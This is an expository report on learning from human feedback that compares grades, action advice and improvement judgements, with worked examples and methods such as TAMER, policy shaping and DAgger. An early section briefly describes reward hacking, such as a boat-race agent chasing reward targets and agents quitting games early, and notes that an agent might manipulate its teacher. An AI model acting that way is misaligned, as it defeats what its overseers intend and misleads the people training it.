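# Learning from human feedback: grades, action advice and improvement judgements compared

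## Three kinds of signal a teacher can give

Learning from human feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the teacher, shapes the behaviour of an artificial system, the agent. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model. The teacher grades what the agent did, tells or shows it what to do, or says that one attempt was better than another, rather than programming the behaviour or writing a formula for success.

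The idea of people teaching machines is about as old as artificial intelligence. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people might teach a machine much as they teach a child, and to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker", an early design for a program that would learn from what people told it. The best-known modern version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train language models. Its teachers mostly compare pairs of outputs. This is so common that, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), people often treat RLHF and learning from preferences as the same thing.

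### Why the agent needs a teacher

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Sometimes the function is easy to write. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) gives the example of a simple grid maze, where the designer can subtract 1 for each time step and add 1 for reaching the goal. In most real settings, the designer has to foresee every obstacle and quantify every trade-off in advance, and a forgotten trade-off can ruin the result. The survey cites an agent in a boat race that learned to hit special targets along the track instead of moving toward the goal, because the targets earned more reward.

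Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. It also explains that when success is too rare for an agent to learn from, designers usually add intermediate rewards for things that tend to accompany success. The agent may then pursue those things for their own sake.

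A person who cannot write a formula for the reward can often still recognise a good result. Kaufmann and colleagues think it is usually impractical for her to supply the reward for every action, because it takes too much effort, the agent would have to wait for her after each move, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. So researchers collect her signals on some of the agent's behaviour and generalise from them. They either adjust the agent's behaviour directly or fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much she would value a behaviour she has not judged.

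Both approaches usually assume, as a modelling choice, that the teacher has an objective in mind and that a reward function hidden from the agent can represent it. Metz and colleagues concede that a true reward function may not exist where people's judgements are subjective and inconsistent, as with matters of taste. Using a human teacher also doesn't fully solve the original problem. An agent that learns from a teacher's approval might learn to manipulate her or exploit her mistakes, and Kaufmann and colleagues say that researchers still debate how effective feedback is against such failures.

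### The vocabulary, with a robot and a rug

A robot has to carry a cup to a table on the far side of a room, and there is a rug in the way. The robot can go straight across the rug, cut over its edge, or take a detour around it. Each step carries a penalty of 1. Each rug cell the robot steps on adds a penalty of $w$, which is how much the teacher minds having the robot on her rug, measured in steps. The robot can count steps and rug cells, but it is not given $w$.

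| Route | Steps | Rug cells | Total reward | Total reward if $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 3 | $-4 - 3w$ | −13 |
| Edge | 6 | 1 | $-6 - w$ | −9 |
| Detour | 10 | 0 | $-10$ | −10 |

A teacher who does not care about the rug ($w = 0$) wants the robot to go straight. One who cares a lot ($w = 5$) wants the detour, because the totals are then −19, −11 and −10. The teacher in this example has $w = 3$, so she wants the edge, with the detour a close second.

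The standard formal frame for such a problem is the Markov decision process. Its parts are simple:

- A **state** $s$ is the situation the agent is in, here the cell on which the robot stands.
- An **action** $a$ is what the agent does there, such as a step to the left. The action leads to a new state, possibly with some chance involved, and the odds depend only on the current state and action (this is the "Markov" part).
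- A **policy** $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, with $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.
- The **reward** $r(s,a)$ is the number attached to taking that action in that state. For the robot it is −1 for a step onto bare floor and $-(1+w)$ for a step onto the rug.

A trajectory $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, for instance one whole trip to the table. Its **return** is the sum of the rewards along the way:

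$$G(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \, r(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. The rug example has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so the straight route, with three steps on the rug and one on the floor, has a return of $3 \times (-4) + (-1) = -13$.

Two further quantities look ahead from a state. The **state value** $V_\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$. The **action value** $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ from then on. The state value is therefore the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. The difference between the two is the **advantage**:

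$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s,a), \qquad A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$$

If we treat the choice of route as a single action that the robot takes at the door, the action values are the returns: −13 for straight, −9 for the edge and −10 for the detour. If the robot picks a route at random, $V$ is about −10.7, and the advantages are roughly −2.3 for straight, +1.7 for the edge and +0.7 for the detour. If the robot always goes straight, $V$ is −13 and the detour has an advantage of +3. Once the robot has learned to take the edge, $V$ is −9 and the detour's advantage is −1. The detour takes the same ten steps and has the same return in every case, but its advantage changes because $V$ depends on the robot's habits. This matters for teaching because, as Kaufmann and colleagues report, some learning algorithms treat a person's grade as an action value and others treat it as an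 advantage.

### What the teacher can say about the rug

Suppose the robot has just gone straight across. With $w = 3$, this is the worst of the three routes, and the teacher wants to correct the robot.

She can give **evaluative feedback**, a grade for how good the agent's own behaviour was. She presses a red button, or says "two out of ten". Najar and Chetouani found grades in the literature in forms including a number between −1 and 1, a plus or minus, a word of praise, and a choice between "correct" and "wrong". Teachers have delivered them by button, voice and gesture, and through electrodes that pick up brain signals. A grade can apply to one step or to a whole trip. A robot that hears "two out of ten" knows that it did badly, but the teacher has not mentioned the edge or the detour, so it has to find out for itself what would have gone better.

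The teacher can give **action advice**, telling the agent which action to take in a given situation, such as "go along the edge of the rug". Arzate Cruz and Igarashi define it as the action that the user *believes* is optimal in that state. "Believes" matters here because the teacher may be wrong about the best route even when she knows what she wants.

Advice can come before the robot sets off or in response to something it did. Advice that replaces or adjusts what the robot did is a **correction**. If the teacher grabs the controls as the robot reaches the rug and steers it round herself, the correction is an **intervention**. As Kaufmann and colleagues note, an agent corrected after a finished attempt can compare its own complete trajectory with the teacher's version, whereas after an intervention it can only estimate how its attempt would have ended. An emergency stop differs from both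 because it halts the robot without offering an alternative. A demonstration, in which the teacher carries the cup to the table herself, amounts to action advice for each state she passes through, and Arzate Cruz and Igarashi class it that way.

She can also wait for another attempt and give an **improvement judgement**, which says that one behaviour is better than another, often the agent's last one, but not that it is the best. On its next trip the robot takes the detour, and she says "better than last time". She is right, since −10 is better than −13. She would have said the same if the robot had taken the edge, so it can't learn from her remark that the edge is the route she wants most. If she has recordings, she can watch two of them and pick the better one without waiting for a second trip, as is usual in RLHF. Metz and colleagues also use a household robot as their example, and imagine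 its owner saying that its dusting was "way better compared to the previous time".

Each of these signals gives the robot some evidence about $w$ without requiring the teacher to state its value, which she may not be able to do.

### Evaluation and instruction in the textbook

The older literature distinguishes two kinds of feedback, evaluative and instructive. In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) explain that purely evaluative feedback tells the learner how well its chosen action did, without revealing whether any other action would have done better or worse. Purely instructive feedback indicates the correct action, whichever action the learner took. It is the basis of supervised learning, where a learner trains on examples labelled with the right answers. Sutton and Barto consider the use of evaluative feedback the feature that most sets reinforcement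 learning apart.

You can tell a grade from action advice by asking whether the signal would have changed if the agent had acted differently. If the robot had taken the edge, its grade would have been higher than two out of ten, but the advice to take the edge would have been the same.

Barto explained in 1995 that a learner given only evaluations has to explore by trying alternatives, comparing their evaluations, and shifting its behaviour towards whatever did better. A learner given good advice can skip this search.

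Barto also asked what evaluative feedback evaluates. This would be easy to answer if each action were a separate trial with its own verdict, but actions have delayed effects. The robot that gets two out of ten on arriving at the table has taken four steps, and the grade doesn't show which one was wrong. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that human teachers add a further delay because they take time to react, and a teacher's grade may refer to one moment or to everything she has seen so far. Working out which actions are responsible for a grade is called the credit assignment problem. Action advice for a particular state largely avoids this problem, because the learner knows which state the advice applies to.

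Improvement judgements fall partly on each side of the textbook's distinction. Like grades, they depend on what the agent did, because the teacher is comparing behaviours she has seen. But they also give the agent a direction for change, towards the detour and away from the straight route, which a single grade cannot do. Corrections are mixed too. The content of "Take the edge" is pure instruction, but the teacher says it only because the robot did something else. Najar and Chetouani likewise observe that someone who corrects an action implies that it was wrong and also supplies the right one.

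### Why the surveys disagree about names

Papers on this subject use the same words for different things. Najar and Chetouani complain that "feedback" means grades in some papers and corrections in others, and that definitions of "advice" are so vague that almost anything qualifies. They define advice as any teaching signal that the teacher can communicate without carrying out the task, so a grade is a kind of advice but a demonstration is not. They then divide the advice that depends on the current situation into guidance, which concerns future actions, and feedback, which concerns past ones. "Take the edge" is therefore guidance before the trip and feedback after it. Comparisons between trajectories count, like grades, as evaluative feedback.

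Kaufmann and colleagues also regard grades and comparisons as evaluative, and separate them by the number of behaviours involved, which is one for a grade and two or more for a comparison. Their class called "improvements" covers corrections and interventions, where the teacher produces a better behaviour herself, but not her remarks that the agent has improved.

The same research group has classified feedback in more than one way. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for collecting several types of feedback, lists comparisons and corrections as separate types, alongside evaluative, demonstrative and descriptive feedback. The group's later framework, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback*, puts preferences under the intention to evaluate, and action advice and corrections under the intention to instruct. It also groups preferences and corrections as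 "relative" feedback on another dimension, because both involve more than one behaviour.

| Survey or framework | Grade | Correction | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najar and Chetouani | evaluative feedback, a form of advice | corrective feedback, a form of advice | evaluative feedback |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | critique, evaluative | "improvement", usually instructive | evaluative |
| Metz and colleagues, *RLHF-Blender* | evaluative | corrective | comparative |
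| Metz and colleagues, *Mapping out the Space* | evaluative, absolute | instructive, relative | evaluative, relative |

Most of these differences in labelling are harmless, because the papers sort signals by different properties (when the signal comes, what the teacher intends, how many behaviours she refers to) and every signal has all of these properties. The differences cause problems when a label leads someone to treat two signals as interchangeable. Metz and colleagues point out in *RLHF-Blender* that software can translate a correction into a comparison, with the corrected trajectory as the preferred one. That works, but it discards part of what the teacher meant. When she says "take the edge", she also ranks the edge above the detour, and a comparison between the edge and the straight route leaves the detour out.

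For that reason, this report uses the narrower meanings from here on. "Action advice" covers only statements of what to do, including corrections, interventions and demonstrations, not grades. Comparisons count as improvement judgements and stay separate from grades, even though most of the surveys call both evaluative. Separating them is useful in practice because a comparison comes with its own baseline, the other behaviour, while a teacher who gives a single grade measures against some standard in her head. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that this standard generally depends on how the agent has been behaving. Real teachers will mix the signals. "No, round the edge, though that was still better than yesterday" combines a grade, a correction and an improvement judgement, and an agent that treats the whole remark as only one of them will lose the rest.

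## The case for grading what the agent did

Supporters of grading first point out that it requires little of a teacher, who only has to watch, form an opinion and press a button. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) note that not everyone is an expert but, as the saying goes, "everyone's a critic". The rug's owner may be bad at steering the robot with a joystick and may not know which route is best, but she can see when it is on her rug.

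Knox and Stone (2009) compare grading with demonstration and advice in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A teacher can't demonstrate a task if the machine has more moving parts than a simple controller can handle, or if controlling it takes training, as with a simulated helicopter. Advice requires her to know what went wrong, but sometimes she knows only that something did. In 2009 she usually had to write advice in a scripting or programming language, because software could not interpret ordinary English. That last objection is much weaker now, but the other two still hold.

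An agent that learns from grades could also, in principle, outperform its teacher, whereas one that copies a demonstrator usually ends up no better than the demonstrator. As Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, the teacher only has to judge the behaviour accurately and needn't be an expert at performing it.

### How TAMER learns from grades

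Knox and Stone built their case into a method called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It uses no reward from the environment. It assumes that the teacher grades according to some function $H(s,a)$ of the state and the action, and the agent learns an estimate of that function, $\hat H$. At each time step:

1. The agent predicts, for every action available in the current state, what grade the teacher would give it.
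2. It takes the action with the highest predicted grade.
3. If the teacher gives a grade $h$, the agent computes the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$ and shifts its model by a fraction of that error.
4. If she gives no grade, the agent leaves the model alone, since she may have looked away, or may be satisfied and have stopped teaching.

The model bases its predictions on features of the situation, so a bad grade on one rug cell also lowers the predictions for similar cells the robot has never visited.

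In step 2, a TAMER agent considers only the next grade, as if the discount factor $\gamma$ were 0, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent would add up all the grades it expects to collect in future. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that the teacher has already looked ahead. Someone teaching checkers will give a low grade to a move that loses no piece now but loses the game later. If her grade already includes the consequences, the agent doesn't have to work them out. It also doesn't need to match her numbers exactly, as long as it ranks the actions in each state the way she does.

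This means the teacher, rather than the agent, has to foresee an action's consequences. Knox and Stone leave open what to do when she can't judge an action soon after seeing it, because part of the behaviour is out of sight or the results come late. There is a separate dispute over whether people grade in this forward-looking way or give something closer to a reward or an advantage.

One objection is that a grade, unlike a correction, does not specify what the agent should do instead. How much this matters depends on the number of alternatives. If there are only two possible actions, grading one as wrong identifies the other as right, but for a robot arm that can move in countless ways, the same grade rules out very little.

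A related worry is that the agent has to try the good action before anyone can praise it. Knox and Stone were surprised to find that always taking the action with the highest predicted grade produced enough exploration in their tasks. Suppose the robot starts with a prediction of 0 for all three routes, goes straight, and receives a grade of −1. If it moves its prediction halfway towards the grade, the prediction for going straight falls to −0.5, so the robot tries another route next time. If the teacher keeps giving bad choices negative grades, the robot will keep switching to the alternatives.

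But suppose the robot tries the detour next, and the teacher gives it +1. The detour's prediction rises to 0.5 while the edge's stays at 0, so the robot takes the detour from then on, although she would have preferred the edge. To prevent this, she must know that the edge exists and withhold praise for the detour. Knox and Stone concede that an agent needs another way of exploring when there are actions the teacher is unaware of or can't evaluate. This weakens the claim that she needn't know the right answer. She can reject bad behaviour without knowing it, but getting this kind of agent to the best behaviour is harder.

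### Working out which action a grade was for

A grade also arrives late. This hardly matters in Tetris, where the player places a falling piece less than once a second, because the teacher can grade each placement before the next. But in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, Knox and Stone's agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. It had already acted again by the time the teacher pressed a key.

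TAMER handles this by spreading the grade over recent actions. It assumes that the teacher had one action in mind, and gives each recent action a credit equal to the probability that it was the one. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of a reaction time of $x$ seconds, an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the grade and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

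and the credits add up to 1. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the grade arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, because nobody reacts within 0.15 seconds. The action before it covers the period from 0.15 to 0.30 seconds ago, of which only the last 0.10 falls in the window, so it gets $0.10/0.40 = 0.25$. The two before that get 0.375 each. The agent then takes the average of the four actions' features, weighted by credit, predicts a grade for this blend, and corrects its model by the error.

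Knox and colleagues suggest a more realistic curve for $f$, based on the psychologist William Hockley's measurements of how long people take to find something on a screen and press a button. It is zero for the first fraction of a second, rises quickly and then tails off. They also point out a case that no such curve can handle, because it assigns feedback only to past steps. If a robot is walking towards a cliff and the teacher repeatedly signals disapproval, she is objecting to the fall that is about to happen. An agent that applies her disapproval only to its past steps might have to fall before it could learn what she was objecting to.

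### Tetris, Mountain Car and bowling

Nine people trained Knox and Stone's Tetris agent with two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. The experimenters told them nothing about how the agent learned, and at least a quarter of them could not program. They practised twice, and the results come from their third agent. Knox and Stone set its score beside published results for agents that had learned without a teacher:

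| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The agents with a teacher were far ahead after three games but ended up thousands of times worse than the best methods. Most teachers stopped grading by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could get the agent to play any better. The table can't show whether the teachers' judgement or the agent's simple linear model limited its play.

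The results in Mountain Car, where nineteen people trained agents, were less dramatic. On average, their agents did better than an ordinary learning algorithm over the first five episodes, but then a version of the algorithm tuned for longer runs caught up. Agents with the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than that version. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, which fits the claim that anyone can grade. Knox and Stone conclude that grades are best for learning fast at the start, and that well-tuned agents learning on their own reach a higher final level.

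The linear model needed features that a programmer had chosen in advance and could not handle raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling, where the agent's only input is the screen. Fifteen minutes of grades could not train a large network from scratch, so they first trained most of it without a teacher to compress the 51,200 pixel values of two successive screens into 100 numbers, which left only a small part to learn from grades. The agent also stored every grade and reused it many times, updating its model from the store every 10 time steps while the teacher graded about once every 25.

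Deep TAMER treats delay more crudely than the original. It assumes that a grade refers to something between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, which at about 20 steps a second means roughly 76 candidates, and it trains the prediction for each of them towards the full grade:

$$\text{loss} = w \,\big[\hat H(s,a) - h\big]^2$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the grade was meant for that step. Most steps in the window did not prompt the grade, so the method relies on having enough grades (around 1,000 per session) for accidental pairings of grades with steps to average out.

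Nine people each played two games to establish their level, practised grading for ten minutes and then trained an agent for fifteen. On average, the agents passed their teachers' scores after seven minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. All nine agents at least matched their teachers, and six beat them. Five other people trained agents with the original TAMER, which learned nothing useful from the pixels. After days of training, deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270.

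This is the best evidence in the early literature that people can teach what they can't do themselves. But the teachers were beginners who had played only two games, and a good result in bowling is easy to recognise because the pins fall over. The teacher's judgement might become unreliable much sooner in a task where good outcomes are harder to recognise.

### Policy shaping, or grades as votes

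TAMER treats a grade as a quantity to predict and maximise. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues objected to turning "yes, that's right" into a number such as +1 or +100, because the remark gives no basis for choosing one number over another. Their algorithm, Advise, treats each grade as evidence about whether an action is right, and allows for the teacher sometimes being wrong.

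Let $C$ be the teacher's consistency, the probability that a vote is correct, and let $d$ be the number of "right" votes for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action is in fact right, each "right" vote had probability $C$ and each "wrong" vote $1-C$. If it is wrong, the two probabilities swap. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

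Votes in opposite directions cancel, so only the difference $d$ matters. With $C = 0.8$ and $d = 3$, the probability is $0.8^3 / (0.8^3 + 0.2^3) = 0.512 / 0.520$, or about 0.985. Equivalently, each net vote multiplies the odds by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, so three net votes make them 64 to 1. With $C = 0.5$, the teacher is voting at random, and the probability stays at 0.5 however often she votes.

Advise assumes that the agent also receives a reward from its environment and learns from it in the usual way. It multiplies the probabilities from the two sources and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose the robot does get such a reward, and that after a few trips its own experience favours going straight:

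| Route | Robot's own estimate | Net votes $d$ | $P(\text{right})$ from votes | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.50 | −1 | 0.200 | 0.22 |
| Edge | 0.20 | +3 | 0.985 | 0.44 |
| Detour | 0.30 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.34 |

The edge is now the most likely choice, but the robot will still try the other routes. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the teacher considers exactly one action right in each state. A vote for the edge then also counts against the other routes, and the combined probability of the edge rises to about 0.97.

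In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the conference where the work appeared, one reviewer objected that counting votes still converts the labels into values. The method does turn labels into numbers, but the count serves as evidence, and its weight depends only on how reliable the teacher is. The programmer therefore never has to decide how many points of game score a "yes" is worth.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. On a scale where 0 is the performance of the same agent without a teacher, Advise with a perfect teacher scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. The best of three methods that turned grades into rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher gave feedback half the time and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger but came third in Pac-Man. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360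 states, Advise still helped without retuning, but the other three methods did not.

However, someone has to estimate $C$. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it learned almost as if it had no teacher. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, but it is risky because the formula then treats a single vote as certain, and if votes are rare, a mistaken one may go uncorrected.

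Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried the method with 26 people, who voted on recorded games of Pac-Man while the algorithm assumed $C = 0.7$. On one board the agent averaged 426 points without a teacher, 444 with a simulated teacher and 462 with the human teachers. On another the averages were 354, 372 and 413. The human teachers did better than the simulated one, contrary to the researchers' expectations, because they accepted several ways of winning. The simulated teacher followed a single winning strategy and voted against moves that belonged to other winning strategies.

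The human teachers stayed silent about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval improved the results, but this is hard to interpret, because the recorded play was better than random and even labelling every move "good" worked better than labelling every move "bad". The recordings also made exploration easier, because the experimenters had played the games themselves and won some of them, so the teachers had good moves to praise before the agent had found any.

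Policy shaping loses some of the appeal of grading. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi note that the teacher should know a near-optimal policy, since her feedback judges whether an action is right, not just whether she liked it. The full version of Advise also needs a reward function, and many people turn to a teacher because they can't write one. In exchange, the agent has a second source of evidence when the teacher is wrong, whereas a TAMER agent has only her grades.

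### Grading in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still refers to these methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train language models, counts TAMER among the first approaches similar to modern RLHF, because people's scores trained a reward model that then guided the agent's behaviour. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts TAMER and Deep TAMER under "reward replacement", since predicted approval replaces the task's own reward. It puts policy shaping and the actor-critic version of COACH among methods that guide the agent without replacing its reward.

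Newer systems are designed to reduce the hours a teacher must spend. GUIDE uses her real-time grades directly as a frequent reward and also trains a model to predict them, so the agent can keep learning after she leaves. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which builds on it, points out that predicting grades one at a time is unreliable because people's standards shift as they watch. A score of 0.5 in the first minute may not mean the same as 0.5 in the tenth. Pref-GUIDE therefore compares grades only within a short time window and trains the reward model on the resulting preferences, so that a moment graded 0.7 ranks above one graded 0.4 a few seconds earlier. Grading stays easy for the teacher, and the method no longer assumes that her scale stays fixed, but it ignores what could be learned from comparing her scores over longer periods.

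Robotics researchers now often combine grades with other signals. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of how people teach robot hands, reports promising results from combining them with corrections. An expert can also use grades to remove bad examples from the training data without knowing the right movement. Leniency remains a problem, because praising too freely does little to change the agent's behaviour. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) uses TAMER to study how this bias relates to the robot's appearance.

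## The case for telling the agent what to do

As Barto pointed out, an agent with good advice can skip the search that grades require. The advice "take the edge" rules out both other routes, and a single piece of advice to a robot arm can rule out countless other movements.

*Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) explains why the advice should come while the robot is doing the task. A few instructions are enough to teach someone to open a door, but not to play tennis. A tennis coach can't foresee every mistake, so she watches the student play and corrects what goes wrong.

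### Why copying a teacher goes wrong

The simplest way to use action advice is to record a teacher doing the task and train the agent by supervised learning to predict her action in each state. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain that the recordings contain only the states that the teacher reaches. After a mistake, the agent may be in a state she never visited, where it has no example to follow and is likely to make another mistake. For example, recordings of a good driver who never drifts to the side of the track don't show how to get back from there.

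Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the agent picks a different action from the teacher's with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that she visits. In the worst case, the first mistake leaves it lost for good, and it pays the full cost of 1 for every remaining step. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ and has a probability of at most $\epsilon$. Adding this up over all the steps gives at most $\epsilon\, T(T+1)/2$, which is never more than $T^2\epsilon$. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the agent's policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the teacher's, then

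$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. That is also the highest total cost any policy could have over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing here. The actual worst case is milder: the chance that the agent has gone wrong by step $t$ is $1 - 0.99^t$, and these chances add up to about 37. So an agent that agrees with its teacher 99% of the time on her recordings could still spend more than a third of the task lost.

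### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to collect the teacher's advice in the states that the agent reaches. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher does the task, and the agent trains on her recorded states and actions.
2. The agent does the task with the policy it has learned, mistakes included.
3. The teacher labels every state the agent reached with the action she would have taken there.
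4. The agent adds these labels to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

If the robot misses the edge and ends up in the middle of the rug, the teacher labels that cell "left, off the rug". Her own trips would never have produced that example, because she never walks there.

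Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, where a kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Agents trained only on the person's own laps did not improve with more data, because those laps were all much alike. DAgger collected about 1,000 labels a lap. After five laps its kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. With an earlier method from two of the same researchers, which switched at random between old and new policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after twenty laps.

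In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so agents that only copied it had no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and they often got stuck there. Agents trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they then received labels for that situation and eventually travelled about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 to 4,300 units per stage.

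### What the linear bound depends on

The guarantee for DAgger is that at least one of the policies it trains satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with the length of the task. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To see where the bound comes from, imagine that the agent acts for some number of steps and the teacher does the rest. Giving the agent one more step makes a difference only if it disagrees with her there, and then it costs at most $u$. There are $T$ such steps, each with an error rate of about $\epsilon_N$, so the total is about $uT\epsilon_N$.

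| Method | Bound on the extra cost | With an error rate of 0.01 and $T = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | $T^2\epsilon$ | 100 |
| DAgger, mistakes easy to undo ($u = 1$) | $uT\epsilon_N$ + constant | 1 + constant |
| DAgger, mistakes impossible to undo ($u = 100$) | $uT\epsilon_N$ + constant | 100 + constant |

The last row describes a serious limitation. DAgger helps when the teacher could recover from the agent's mistakes, because it teaches the agent to recover too. If the robot drops the cup and the cup breaks, nobody can show the robot how to recover, and in the worst case DAgger's bound is no better than the bound for copying.

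The table also assumes that both methods have the same error rate, although the two rates are measured on different states. For copying, $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the states the teacher visits. For DAgger, $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best policy the agent could have learned, averaged over all the states its successive policies visited. Those states are more varied than the teacher's and may be harder to get right. But even an error rate of 0.05 would give DAgger only 5 plus the constant, so it can keep its advantage even if its error rate is much higher than copying's.

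The proof needs enough rounds of training, roughly in proportion to $uT$, and in this form it assumes unlimited data in each round. It also needs a loss function with a single well-behaved minimum (a strongly convex one) or a learning algorithm with a similar guarantee. Deep neural networks generally don't meet that condition, so for them the theorem helps explain why the method works but doesn't guarantee that it will. The guarantee is also relative to the teacher, so an agent that learns from a bad driver can drive just as badly without violating it.

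DAgger also requires a lot of work from the teacher. Twenty laps of the kart game produce about 20,000 steering labels for one track, and the Mario agents used 100,000. She has to know the right action in every state the agent's mistakes lead to, and give it without being in control. Naming the right joystick position for a picture of a skidding kart is harder than driving out of the skid. Researchers have tried to reduce this work while keeping the benefit of action advice, either by accepting vaguer advice or by letting her choose when to give it.

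### "More" or "less": corrective COACH

Someone watching a robot approach the rug can say that it is moving too fast without knowing what its speed should be in metres per second. Corrective COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans) needs only this kind of remark. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar proposed it in 2015, according to *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019). Despite the shared acronym, it is a different method from the actor-critic COACH, which learns from grades. Najar and Chetouani trace the idea to "advice-operators", a set of ready-made numerical changes that a teacher could apply to a recorded stretch of behaviour.

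For each dimension of the action, such as speed or steering angle, the teacher signals $h = +1$ for "more" or $h = -1$ for "less", or stays silent. The designer chooses a basic step size $e$. If the policy computes the action as a weighted sum of features $\phi(s)$ of the state, a correction changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = |\hat h(s)|\; h\, e\, \phi(s)$$

The factor $\hat h(s)$ is the agent's prediction of the correction it will get in state $s$. After each correction, the prediction moves part of the way towards $h$. A teacher who keeps saying "less" pushes the prediction towards −1, and the steps grow. If she starts alternating between "more" and "less", the action is probably about right, and the steps shrink as the prediction moves towards 0.

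Suppose the robot approaches the rug at 0.8 metres per second, $e$ is 0.2, and the prediction starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the latest feedback each time. If she says "slower" three times, the prediction falls to −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, and the speed to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.375. If she then says "faster", the prediction rises to about 0.06, and the speed rises by only about 0.01. The pseudocode in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) follows this rule. *Learning Gaussian Policies* adds a small constant to the factor so the steps never shrink to zero.

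Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018) adapted the method to neural networks in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. Their agent turns each correction into a training example whose label is the action it took plus $h \cdot e$, and it trains again on recent examples stored in a memory. These labels can go out of date, because an action meant to speed the agent up may be too fast once it has sped up. The memory kept only the latest 200 or 1,000 examples, depending on the task.

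Ten people, each with about five minutes of practice, trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart and to drive a simulated racing car from raw images. Their agents learned much faster than a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. An experienced teacher spent about 75 minutes training a racing agent that averaged 903 points, where 900 counts as solving the game. Published reinforcement learning results that Pérez-Dattari and colleagues list for comparison range from 343 to 906. With the same method, a small real robot learned to drive around a track using its camera, without any reward function.

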